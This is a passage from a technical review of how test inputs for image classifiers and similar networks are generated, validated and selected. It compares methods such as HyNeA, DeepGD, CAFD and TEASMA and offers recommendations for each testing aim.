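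A more recent diffusion method, HyNeA, adapts the generator separately for each test and penalises large changes to the picture. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) compares it with GIFTbench, the diffusion generator from the study by Maryam and colleagues, and with Mimicry, which uses a GAN. On ImageNet, HyNeA and GIFTbench made the classifiers fail every time, and Mimicry did so in 82 to 95% of cases. People judged that the original label still fitted 79% of HyNeA's images, 46% of GIFTbench's and 29% of Mimicry's, so a method's failure rate doesn't show how many of its failures are real. They rated only 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry and four from GIFTbench, and they didn't agree very well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.34). HyNeA probably does preserve labels better than Mimicry, but four images are too few for a useful estimate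 of GIFTbench's rate.

A tester can also make an existing generator more cautious. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a setting called truncation, which pulls a GAN towards its most typical pictures:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w is the list of numbers from which the GAN draws a picture, w̄ is the average list, and ψ lies between 0 and 1. If one number in the list is 6 and its average is 2, a ψ of 0.6 moves it to 4.4. For each setting, the researchers tried seeds until they had 25 images that changed the classifier's answer, and two assessors judged whether each image still showed its original class. The "adaptive" setting lowers ψ step by step for each seed until the image is acceptable.

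| Setting | MNIST: valid | MNIST: valid failures per 100 seeds | CIFAR-10: valid | CIFAR-10: valid failures per 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 44% | 2.2 | 52% | 4.7 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 4.4 | 68% | 10.7 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68% | 3.8 | 64% | 13.5 |
| Adaptive | 60% | 9.3 | 52% | 5.1 |

Moderate truncation helps on both data sets but somewhat reduces variety. The adaptive setting mainly saves computing time. Merabishvili and colleagues conclude that it minimises human effort, but they measure effort in seeds per valid image, and the assessors look at 25 images whatever the setting. On MNIST, those 25 images would include 20 real failures with ψ at 0.6 and 15 with the adaptive setting. The gap between 80% and 68% is only three images, which could easily be chance. The assessors also knew the original class and answered yes or no, which probably makes people more lenient than choosing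 from a list of digits.

While searching for failures, some generators check that each picture still shows the intended object. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses a language model to add details to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and a diffusion model to draw the result. It discards any picture in which an object detector can't find a dragonfly. Of the remaining pictures, it keeps the one that is hardest for a stand-in classifier, then adds another detail. In one comparison, the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers fell from 77% after one round to 24% after three.

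To check the detector, seven people looked at 699 pictures made without it and agreed with it on 521. It wrongly rejected 99 pictures and wrongly accepted 79, so roughly one in seven of the accepted pictures lacked the object. The share may be higher in the final tests, which keep the hardest picture, because a picture with no dragonfly in it is very hard to classify as a dragonfly. The details added to captions can also make a failure doubtful even when the label is correct. One caption places the dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, and a classifier that answers "cup" has named something that is there. The same problem arises with ImageNet photographs that show several objects.

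### Recognisable but unrealistic

Researchers disagree about whether a failure counts if the image is easy to recognize but unrealistic, such as a black-and-white drawing of a house number. Riccio and Tonella treat realism as a separate matter and accept an extremely unrealistic, digitally altered image of a dog, provided people can tell what it is. Weissl and colleagues consider cartoon-like images "arguably not valid" even if the object is identifiable. Ghobari and colleagues told their labellers to reject images with unnatural lighting or objects that the edit had invented, even if they could still make out the equipment.

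The strict view makes sense for reliability. An engineer learns little about how often a system will fail in use from pictures it will never receive, and Ghobari and colleagues point out that time spent on such pictures leaves less for flaws that matter.

An input that rarely occurs naturally can still matter for security, because an attacker chooses the input. Riccio and Tonella accordingly consider pixel noise more relevant to security testing than to testing whether a system does its job. Its relevance then depends on whether an attacker can deliver it. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign does not. The same noisy 5 could therefore expose a serious failure in a service that accepts uploaded cheques but be irrelevant to a sealed camera on a factory line.

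Some unrealistic failures are also worth keeping because they can help diagnose a fault. A network that misreads clear black-and-white house numbers may be relying on colour, which would also make it less accurate at dusk. Testing it on real photographs taken at dusk could confirm this, but until then it is only a hypothesis.

An image can also be realistic but unrecognisable. Ghobari and colleagues reject a snow scene because the white-out hides the equipment even from experts, but a camera in a Canadian winter may well take such pictures. No answer about the insulator would be right, so the test has to check whether the system declines to give one. A generator that only compares labels can't check this.

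*TestifAI* (2026), a testing method that combines several alterations at different strengths, leaves users to decide whether a failure is real. It keeps severe cases and gives estimates of their robustness and validity. For images, the validity estimate comes from a realism score that measures how far a set of altered pictures departs from ordinary ones. Two pictures can have the same score even when people can identify only one of them, so users who rely on the score alone may keep the one that people cannot identify.

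## Which failing tests are worth keeping

After discarding the invalid images, a tester may still have thousands of real failures to inspect and to rerun on every new version of the network. A tester with unlabelled photographs has to choose among them before labelling them, because labelling costs money and most of the photographs will probably not be failures. In both cases, the usual advice is to keep tests that reveal different faults and drop those that repeat a fault already found.

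### The redundancy argument

In their paper on DeepGD, a method of test selection, Aghababaeyan and colleagues compare two imaginary sets of ten tests. Seven tests fail in one set, but several of those seven are nearly alike. Only four fail in the other, each because of a different fault. They prefer the set with four failures because it tells the developer about more weaknesses. The argument has four premises:

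1. Many failures share a cause.
2. The tester's fault types track those causes.
3. One test per type is enough.
4. The tester wants to find as many faults as possible.

There is decent evidence that failures share causes. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* repeated the cluster retraining check on digits, steering angles, Android apps and film reviews. Retraining on 85% of one failure cluster raised accuracy by 67 to 87 percentage points on the rest of that cluster, depending on the data, and by 16 to 32 points on other clusters. Some of this gap would appear for any group of similar inputs, as in earlier versions of the check.

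The idea that one test per type is enough comes from ordinary software, where testers assume that inputs running the same code will all pass or all fail. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't hold for neural networks, because an attacker can make two images that look the same but get different answers from the network.

In the twelve failing digits from the first section, the fault types, defined by label pair, don't match the visible causes. A tester who can keep only three of the digits could choose a thin 4, a thin 7 and an open-topped 9, which cover three label pairs but only two causes, because the 4 and the 7 both have thin strokes. Choosing a closed-top 4, a thin 4 and an open-topped 9 instead would cover three causes but only two label pairs.

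There are 220 ways to choose three of the twelve digits, and 78 of them cover three label pairs. Of those 78, 24 cover only two causes, so a tester who picks at random among the choices that cover three label pairs has a nearly one-in-three chance of missing a cause that three digits could have covered. Sorting by label pair is still much better than not sorting, because a completely random choice covers three causes only a third of the time.

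### Fault detection rate

To compare selection methods, researchers need a score that ignores repeated faults. The DeepGD paper defines the fault detection rate as

FDR(S) = |F_S| / min(|S|, |F|),

where S is the set of selected tests, F_S the faults they reveal, and F all the faults that the whole pool reveals. The denominator is the largest number of faults that the set could have revealed. Three tests can reveal at most three faults, so the thin 4, the thin 7 and the open-topped 9 score 3/3 if the tester counts label pairs as faults and 2/3 if the tester counts causes. Most studies that use the rate count failure clusters.

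The fault detection rate can fall even as a method finds more faults. On a 12-layer network with 187 clusters, DeepGD scored 59% with 100 tests and 57% with 300. Those scores correspond to about 59 and 107 faults, because the rate divides by the number of tests or the number of clusters, whichever is smaller. The rate is useful for comparing methods that select the same number of tests, but not for deciding how many tests to select.

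### Geometric diversity

A tester can't count faults before labelling the images, so researchers look for something they can measure without labels. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest the variety of the images themselves. Their preferred measure, geometric diversity, is

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ),

where V is a table with one row of features for each image in the set S, and det is the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. The result is the squared volume of the box that has the images' feature vectors as its edges.

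With two images and two features, the box is a parallelogram, and the score is the square of its area. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give an area of 1 and a score of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give an area of 0.1 and a score of 0.01. Two identical images score 0, so a tester has to remove duplicates first. The score also depends on the length of the vectors, so doubling both multiplies it by 16, although the images differ in the same way as before.

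The measure needs neither labels nor the network under test, since a separate network, VGG-16, supplies the features. Its main limit is that the determinant is always zero when a set has more images than features, so for larger sets the tester has to use a layer with more features. Determinants of large tables overflow a computer's number format, so the researchers work with the logarithm.

Researchers tested whether geometric diversity reflects variety by building 20 sets of 100 images from a single class, then replacing some images with ones from a second class, a third, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose with each added class. The standard deviation of the features mostly rose but occasionally dipped. Standard deviation is known to sometimes be higher for a less varied set. For example, four images with values of 0, 0, 10 and 10 for a feature have a standard deviation of 5,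 while more varied images with values of 0, 3, 7 and 10 have one of only 3.8. A third measure, based on how well the set can be compressed, didn't rise at all and took about an hour per set.

### Do varied tests reveal more faults?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each set's geometric diversity with the number of failure clusters it revealed. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the sets in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across four combinations of network and data set, all 20 coefficients were between 0.25 and 0.39, which is a weak but consistent relationship. With a coefficient of 0.3, the more diverse of two random sets reveals more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

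Seven measures of coverage, most of them forms of neuron coverage, did worse. Their coefficients ran from about −0.30 to 0.36, and most were too small to distinguish from chance. One measure counts the neurons that a test pushes outside the range of values they took in training. On a digit classifier, its coefficient was −0.30 for sets of 100 images and 0.32 for sets of 200, so it would have helped a tester using the larger sets but misled one using the smaller sets.

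In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no significant correlation between a test set's diversity and the share of its tests that fail. The relationship appeared only when they counted clusters of failures, and they suspect that repeated failures had hidden it. But VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the clusters, so a set with more varied features might cover more clusters even if the clusters had little to do with the network's weaknesses. As described earlier, the researchers found that clusters of the whole test set behave differently from failure clusters, which is evidence against this explanation, but they checked only two networks.

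*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* used variety to choose the test images, with budgets of 50 to 200 tests. Across 22 classifier settings, sets chosen for geometric diversity revealed 2.7 clusters on average, the same as sets chosen at random. This is expected when networks are accurate. If a digit classifier is right 98.7% of the time, a hundred very different digits will probably include only one or two failures, too few to reveal many faults.

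Neuron coverage did well on one kind of task, predicting a steering angle. Across eight settings, the tests with the highest coverage included 66 failures and revealed 11.9 clusters on average, compared with 38 failures and 7.5 clusters for random tests. So the evidence against neuron coverage is strong for image classifiers but doesn't extend to every network.

### Combining uncertainty and variety

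DeepGD looks for tests that are both varied and likely to fail. It estimates the likelihood of failure from the network's uncertainty, using the DeepGini score. For a budget of 100 tests, the program works as follows:

1. Draw 700 random sets of 100 images.
2. Pair up sets, sort the images in each by DeepGini score, and pick a random split, such as 40 and 60. The top 40 images of one set and the top 60 of the other form one new set, and the remaining images form another.
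3. In most of the new sets, find the 2% of images with the lowest DeepGini scores. Replace the half of them that add least to geometric diversity with random new images.
4. Keep the best sets and return to step 2, for 300 rounds.

The program keeps a set as a candidate unless another set beats it on one score and at least matches it on the other. Suppose three sets have average DeepGini scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 and diversity scores of 90, 100 and 85. The program drops the third because the first is better on both scores. It then picks the set closest to an ideal that combines the best of each score, here 0.6 and 100. The published distance formula doesn't rescale the scores, so the first set is 10 away from the ideal and the second only 0.1. Unless the program rescales them somewhere else, it will usually favour the more diverse set.

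Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on the six networks for which they had already counted clusters. MaxP, the simplest rival, picks the images for which the network's highest probability is lowest. These are the average fault detection rates over the six networks:

| Method | 100 tests | 300 tests | 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |
| MaxP | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| ATS | 43% | 54% | 67% |
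| DeepGini | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Distance-based surprise | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| Neuron coverage | 13% | 19% | 26% |
| Random selection | 12% | 21% | 31% |

DeepGD has the highest average at each size, but most of the improvement over random selection comes from uncertainty. With 100 tests, MaxP, which selects by uncertainty alone, finds about 32 more faults than random selection, and DeepGD finds about three more than MaxP. On Fashion-MNIST the two tie at 500 tests, although the paper's text reports that DeepGD wins on every network at that size. Separate runs of DeepGD on one network also differ by several points, with rates from 36% to 43% for 100 tests on Fashion-MNIST.

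The genetic search can also do worse than sorting by confidence. Replacing either the sorting in step 2 or the choice of images in step 3 with simpler versions lowered the rate with 100 tests to 49–54% on the 12-layer network and 31–38% on Fashion-MNIST, below MaxP's 55% and 39%.

The researchers argue that they can recommend only DeepGD with confidence, because the second-best method changes from network to network. DeepGini, for example, found 44% of the faults in one digit classifier with 300 tests, while DeepGD found 54%. This is a fair reason to use DeepGD to avoid choosing a method that does poorly on a particular network. DeepGD takes three to fourteen minutes, compared with about five seconds for MaxP, but the difference hardly matters next to the cost of labelling. There is still some doubt about the size of its advantage, because DeepGD spreads its tests over the same VGG-16 features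 that define the clusters, and a gain of two or three points could come partly from that overlap. Counting clusters with features from a different network would settle the question.

DeepGD's tests were also useful for retraining. Adding 300 of them to the training data gave, on average, 38% of the accuracy gain from adding a full set of altered test images. That full set is five times the size of the test set. The other three methods gave 30 to 32%. Accuracy on the unaltered test images also rose, but those images include the 300 the network had just trained on. On the house-number data, 300 images are 1.15% of the test set and the gain was 1.24 points, so learning those images could explain almost all of it. The comparison left out random selection, which is a strong alternative for choosing retraining data.

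### Learning from failures on the training images

DeepGD scales poorly to large collections such as ImageNet. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, propose a faster method that learns from the images the network got wrong during training. CAFD is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, and it predicts whether the network will fail on a given image. It uses three kinds of information:

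- The network's own output, including its probabilities, its raw scores and its DeepGini score.
- The agreement of the nearest training images with the network's answer, with closer images counting for more. If three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two have the label that the network predicted, the agreement is 0.5.
- The track record of the things in the picture.

The track record is new. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, can measure how well a word fits an image. The method finds the ten words that fit best and looks up a concept failure ratio for each:

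CFR(c) = (failing training images with concept c) / (all training images with concept c).

If the network failed on 60 of 400 training images with snow and on 200 of 10,000 with grass, its failure rates are 0.15 and 0.02, so a new image with snow is more suspicious than one with grass. CAFD uses a single matrix to translate the network's internal features into CLIP's instead of running CLIP on each new image. This saves time but loses some accuracy.

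The table compares CAFD's fault detection rate with that of the best of five other methods in each case. The five include DeepGini and the neighbour-based DATIS. The budget is a share of the test set.

| Data set | Clusters | 1%: CAFD | 1%: best other | 5%: CAFD | 5%: best other | 12%: CAFD | 12%: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 319 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
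| CIFAR-100 | 690 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | 5,801 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

CAFD scored highest at every budget. At the 1% budget, it gained 7, 10 and 5 points. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report these gains as 22%, 31% and 21%, which are the shares of the remaining gap to a perfect score that CAFD closed. They left out DeepGD because it needs too much computation on large data sets, so it is unclear which of the two is better where both can run. CAFD also needs the training data, and it has few failures to learn from when a network has nearly memorised its training images.

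On ImageNet, a budget of 1% is 500 images, so a rate of 0.81 means that those images revealed about 405 different clusters. At least that many of the images must have been failures. With 5,801 clusters, repeats are rare, so a method that finds many failures will almost automatically find many clusters.

CAFD also scores each image separately and selects those with the highest scores. It doesn't check whether the selected images are alike, yet it finds more distinct faults than RTS, a competing method that deliberately selects varied images. This is some evidence against the view that a tester must select for variety.

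### Directed testing

*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* argues that testers should rank inputs by how close they come to producing a wrong label, and shouldn't select for variety at all. Engineers test ordinary software with varied inputs because a bug can be of any kind and anywhere in the program. When they are looking for a specific kind of bug, such as two processes changing the same data at once, they use directed testing, which favours inputs that bring the program closer to that bug. Directed testing suits neural networks because they have a simple structure, mostly multiplications and additions, and the tester is looking for one specific thing, a wrong label.

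The paper applies this to altered copies of labelled images. Its margin score for an altered copy x′ is

max over j ≠ i of (f_j(x′) − f_i(x′)),

where i is the seed's true label and f_j is the network's raw score for label j. If a copy of a 4 gets a score of 6 for 4 and 4 for 9, and lower scores for everything else, its margin score is −2. At zero the network is undecided, and above zero it gives a wrong answer. A second score uses the training loss in the same way.

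The method can estimate these scores without running the network on every copy. One calculation on the seed gives a slope for each pixel, which measures how much the margin changes as that pixel changes. Multiplying each slope by the change in its pixel and adding the results predicts how much a copy's margin will differ from the seed's. If the seed has a margin of −2 and the predicted changes for two noisy copies are +1.5 and +0.2, the tester tries the copy with the estimated margin of −0.5 first. The estimate works for faint noise but is unreliable for a rotation, which changes many pixels by a large amount, so the tester has to run the network for such changes.

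The directed scores found wrong answers better than the diversity measures did under both kinds of alteration. The gap was widest for faint noise, where inputs that ranked high on diversity hardly ever caused failures. This is a convincing result about finding failures, but it doesn't answer the redundancy argument, because a method can find many failures that all come from one fault. The margin score also needs the seed's true label, so a tester with unlabelled photographs has to use uncertainty instead.

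Film reviews provide the clearest case against counting only failures. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, distance-based surprise (DSA) selected 125 reviews to test a classifier that was 87% accurate. On average, 123 of them were failures, but they belonged to just two clusters, while random selection found 21 failures in four clusters. On a similar classifier, with budgets of 500 to 1,000 reviews, DSA averaged 610 failures in 2.7 clusters, while a method that picks some of its tests at random averaged 193 in 16.7.

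The results suggest that searching directly for failures is a good first step when the network has many weaknesses and the budget is small. With few classes or a large budget, repeated failures accumulate and the tester needs a way to remove them.

### Judging a test set before labelling it

Neither approach shows whether a test set is good enough. A network's 97% score means little if the set could hardly reveal any faults. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) predicts a set's fault detection rate before anybody labels the set. It uses the training images, for which the labels and the network's failures are already known, to measure how the fault detection rate depends on a score that is easier to compute, and fits a curve to that relationship. For a new test set, the tester calculates the easier score and reads the predicted rate off the curve, along with a range of uncertainty.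 If the prediction is too low, the tester adds images before labeling the set.

The most accurate score that takes little compute was a mutation score, which measures how many deliberately damaged copies of the network the tests expose. The result depends heavily on the exact definition. For example, a test set might contain four digits, two 3s, a 5 and a 7, which the original network reads correctly. One damaged copy misreads a 3 and the 5, and another misreads all four. If one misread digit is enough to expose a copy, the tests expose both and score 1. The DeepMutation version counts the digit classes in which the tests expose each copy. That gives two classes for the first copy and three for the second, out of ten for each, so the score is 5/20, or 0.25.

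Across seven networks and six image collections, predictions from the mutation score had a typical error of 9 percentage points. Predictions from two other scores, one based on surprise and the other on how well the tests cover the input distribution, were off by 17 and 18 points. A mutation-score prediction of 70% usually means a true rate of about 61 to 79%, which is accurate enough to reject a poor test set but not to choose between two similar ones. The curves were mostly far from straight lines and differed widely between networks, so a tester has to fit a new one for each network and can't use the raw score directly.

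TEASMA makes its mutants by altering networks after training. These mutants resemble developers' real mistakes less closely than those made by retraining, but this matters less here because the method needs only a score that rises and falls with the fault detection rate. In a trial on one digit classifier, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues needed 49 minutes with this kind of mutant and 123 hours with DeepCrime's. They still predict a count of failure clusters, so their predictions have all the weaknesses of that count.

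### The best choice depends on the aim

The redundancy argument assumes that the tester wants to find faults, but testers may also want to estimate a network's accuracy on new data or collect images for retraining. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* compared 15 selection rules on all three aims, using 13 networks and 30 settings that included altered, newer and unusually distributed inputs. The table shows the averages for four of the rules over the 22 settings with classifiers. The selected sets averaged 125 tests.

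| Rule | Failures found | Clusters found | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | Accuracy gained by retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | 10.2 | 73.1 | −0.3 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 6.9 | 35.9 | 3.6 |
| Geometric diversity | 16 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Random selection | 16 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 (steering included) |

The rule that found the most faults was the worst for both other aims. It estimates accuracy badly because it selects mostly failing tests. If 105 of 125 tests fail, the network looks 16% accurate, whatever its real accuracy. A random sample doesn't have this bias. For a network that is 95% accurate, the typical error with 125 random tests is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 125), or about 2 points, which is close to what the study measured. Geometric diversity does nearly as well, probably because it doesn't use the network and so doesn't favour failures. Four rules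 designed to estimate accuracy did worse than random selection.

DSA's success at finding faults needs an independent check. Its hit rate of 123 failures out of 125, on a network that is right 87% of the time, is remarkable for a rule that should not use the true labels. In the DeepGD experiments, DSA found fewer faults than DeepGini in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. A program that accidentally used the true labels to calculate surprise would produce such a high hit rate, though the unusual inputs in the newer study might also explain some of the difference.

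The rules differ little in retraining, apart from DSA, which did poorly. The best rule for classifiers, a form of neuron coverage, gained 4.4 points. Most rules gained more than 30 points in one setting with adversarial digits, and that setting contributes a large part of every average. The ranking also changed with the budget, as choosing by the standard deviation of features was the worst rule with 50 tests and the best with 200.

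Retraining sometimes lowered accuracy. On one film-review classifier, all 15 rules lowered it, by between 1.0 and 3.2 points. On Android apps from 2019, retraining on the apps selected by DSA lowered it by 28 points. The researchers had retrained that network without the original training data, using only the selected apps, almost all of which were failures. A network retrained only on failures can lose accuracy on ordinary cases.

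### When one test per type is not enough

A single valid failure may be enough to show that a weakness exists, but repairing the weakness takes more. The experiments showing that clusters of failures respond to retraining used 85% of each cluster, and nobody has published the same experiment with one image. Retraining on 1, 5 and 20 images from a cluster, and testing on the rest, would show how many images a repair needs. The DeepGD paper leaves the link between fault detection and repair to future work.

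A single test is also poor evidence that a repair has worked. Suppose the network still misreads 40% of thin 7s after retraining. One thin 7 kept from the old failures has a 60% chance of passing, and the tester may conclude that the fault is gone. With five different thin 7s, the chance that all of them pass is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Counting types also gives each one the same weight. A cheque reader might make one kind of mistake on 100 of every 10,000 cheques, costing 1 euro each time, and another on one cheque in 10,000, costing 1,000 euros. The rare mistake costs ten times as much overall, yet a clustering algorithm would probably discard it as noise. No selection rule based on uncertainty or variety takes cost into account, so a person has to decide which failures are severe.

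The kept tests also become outdated, because a retrained network may fail on images that the old one got right. DeepGD and CAFD choose tests based on one network's output, and the experiments with borrowed tests showed that tests made for one network miss many of the failure clusters in another. Rerunning only the old failures shows whether they are fixed but doesn't reveal new ones.

### What to keep for each aim

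Whatever the aim, a generated failure has to be valid before it is worth keeping. After that, the evidence supports different rules for different aims:

- To find as many weaknesses as possible on a small labelling budget, label the images that the network is least sure about, and remove near copies first. After labelling, sort the failures by label pair or cluster and keep two or three from each. For a network that predicts a number, neuron coverage is worth trying.
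- To estimate accuracy, label a random sample and keep all of it, including the tests that pass. Never mix in tests chosen because they were likely to fail.
- To retrain, keep many varied examples of each type and train on them together with the original data. Hold some back from every type to check the repair. Compare the result with retraining on a random selection of the same size, because the gain from a clever rule is often small.
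- To check the next version of a network, keep several old failures of each type, some similar images that the network got right, and a random sample. Then search for new failures in the new version as well.
- For a system that can hurt people, keep every severe failure, even one that resembles no other.
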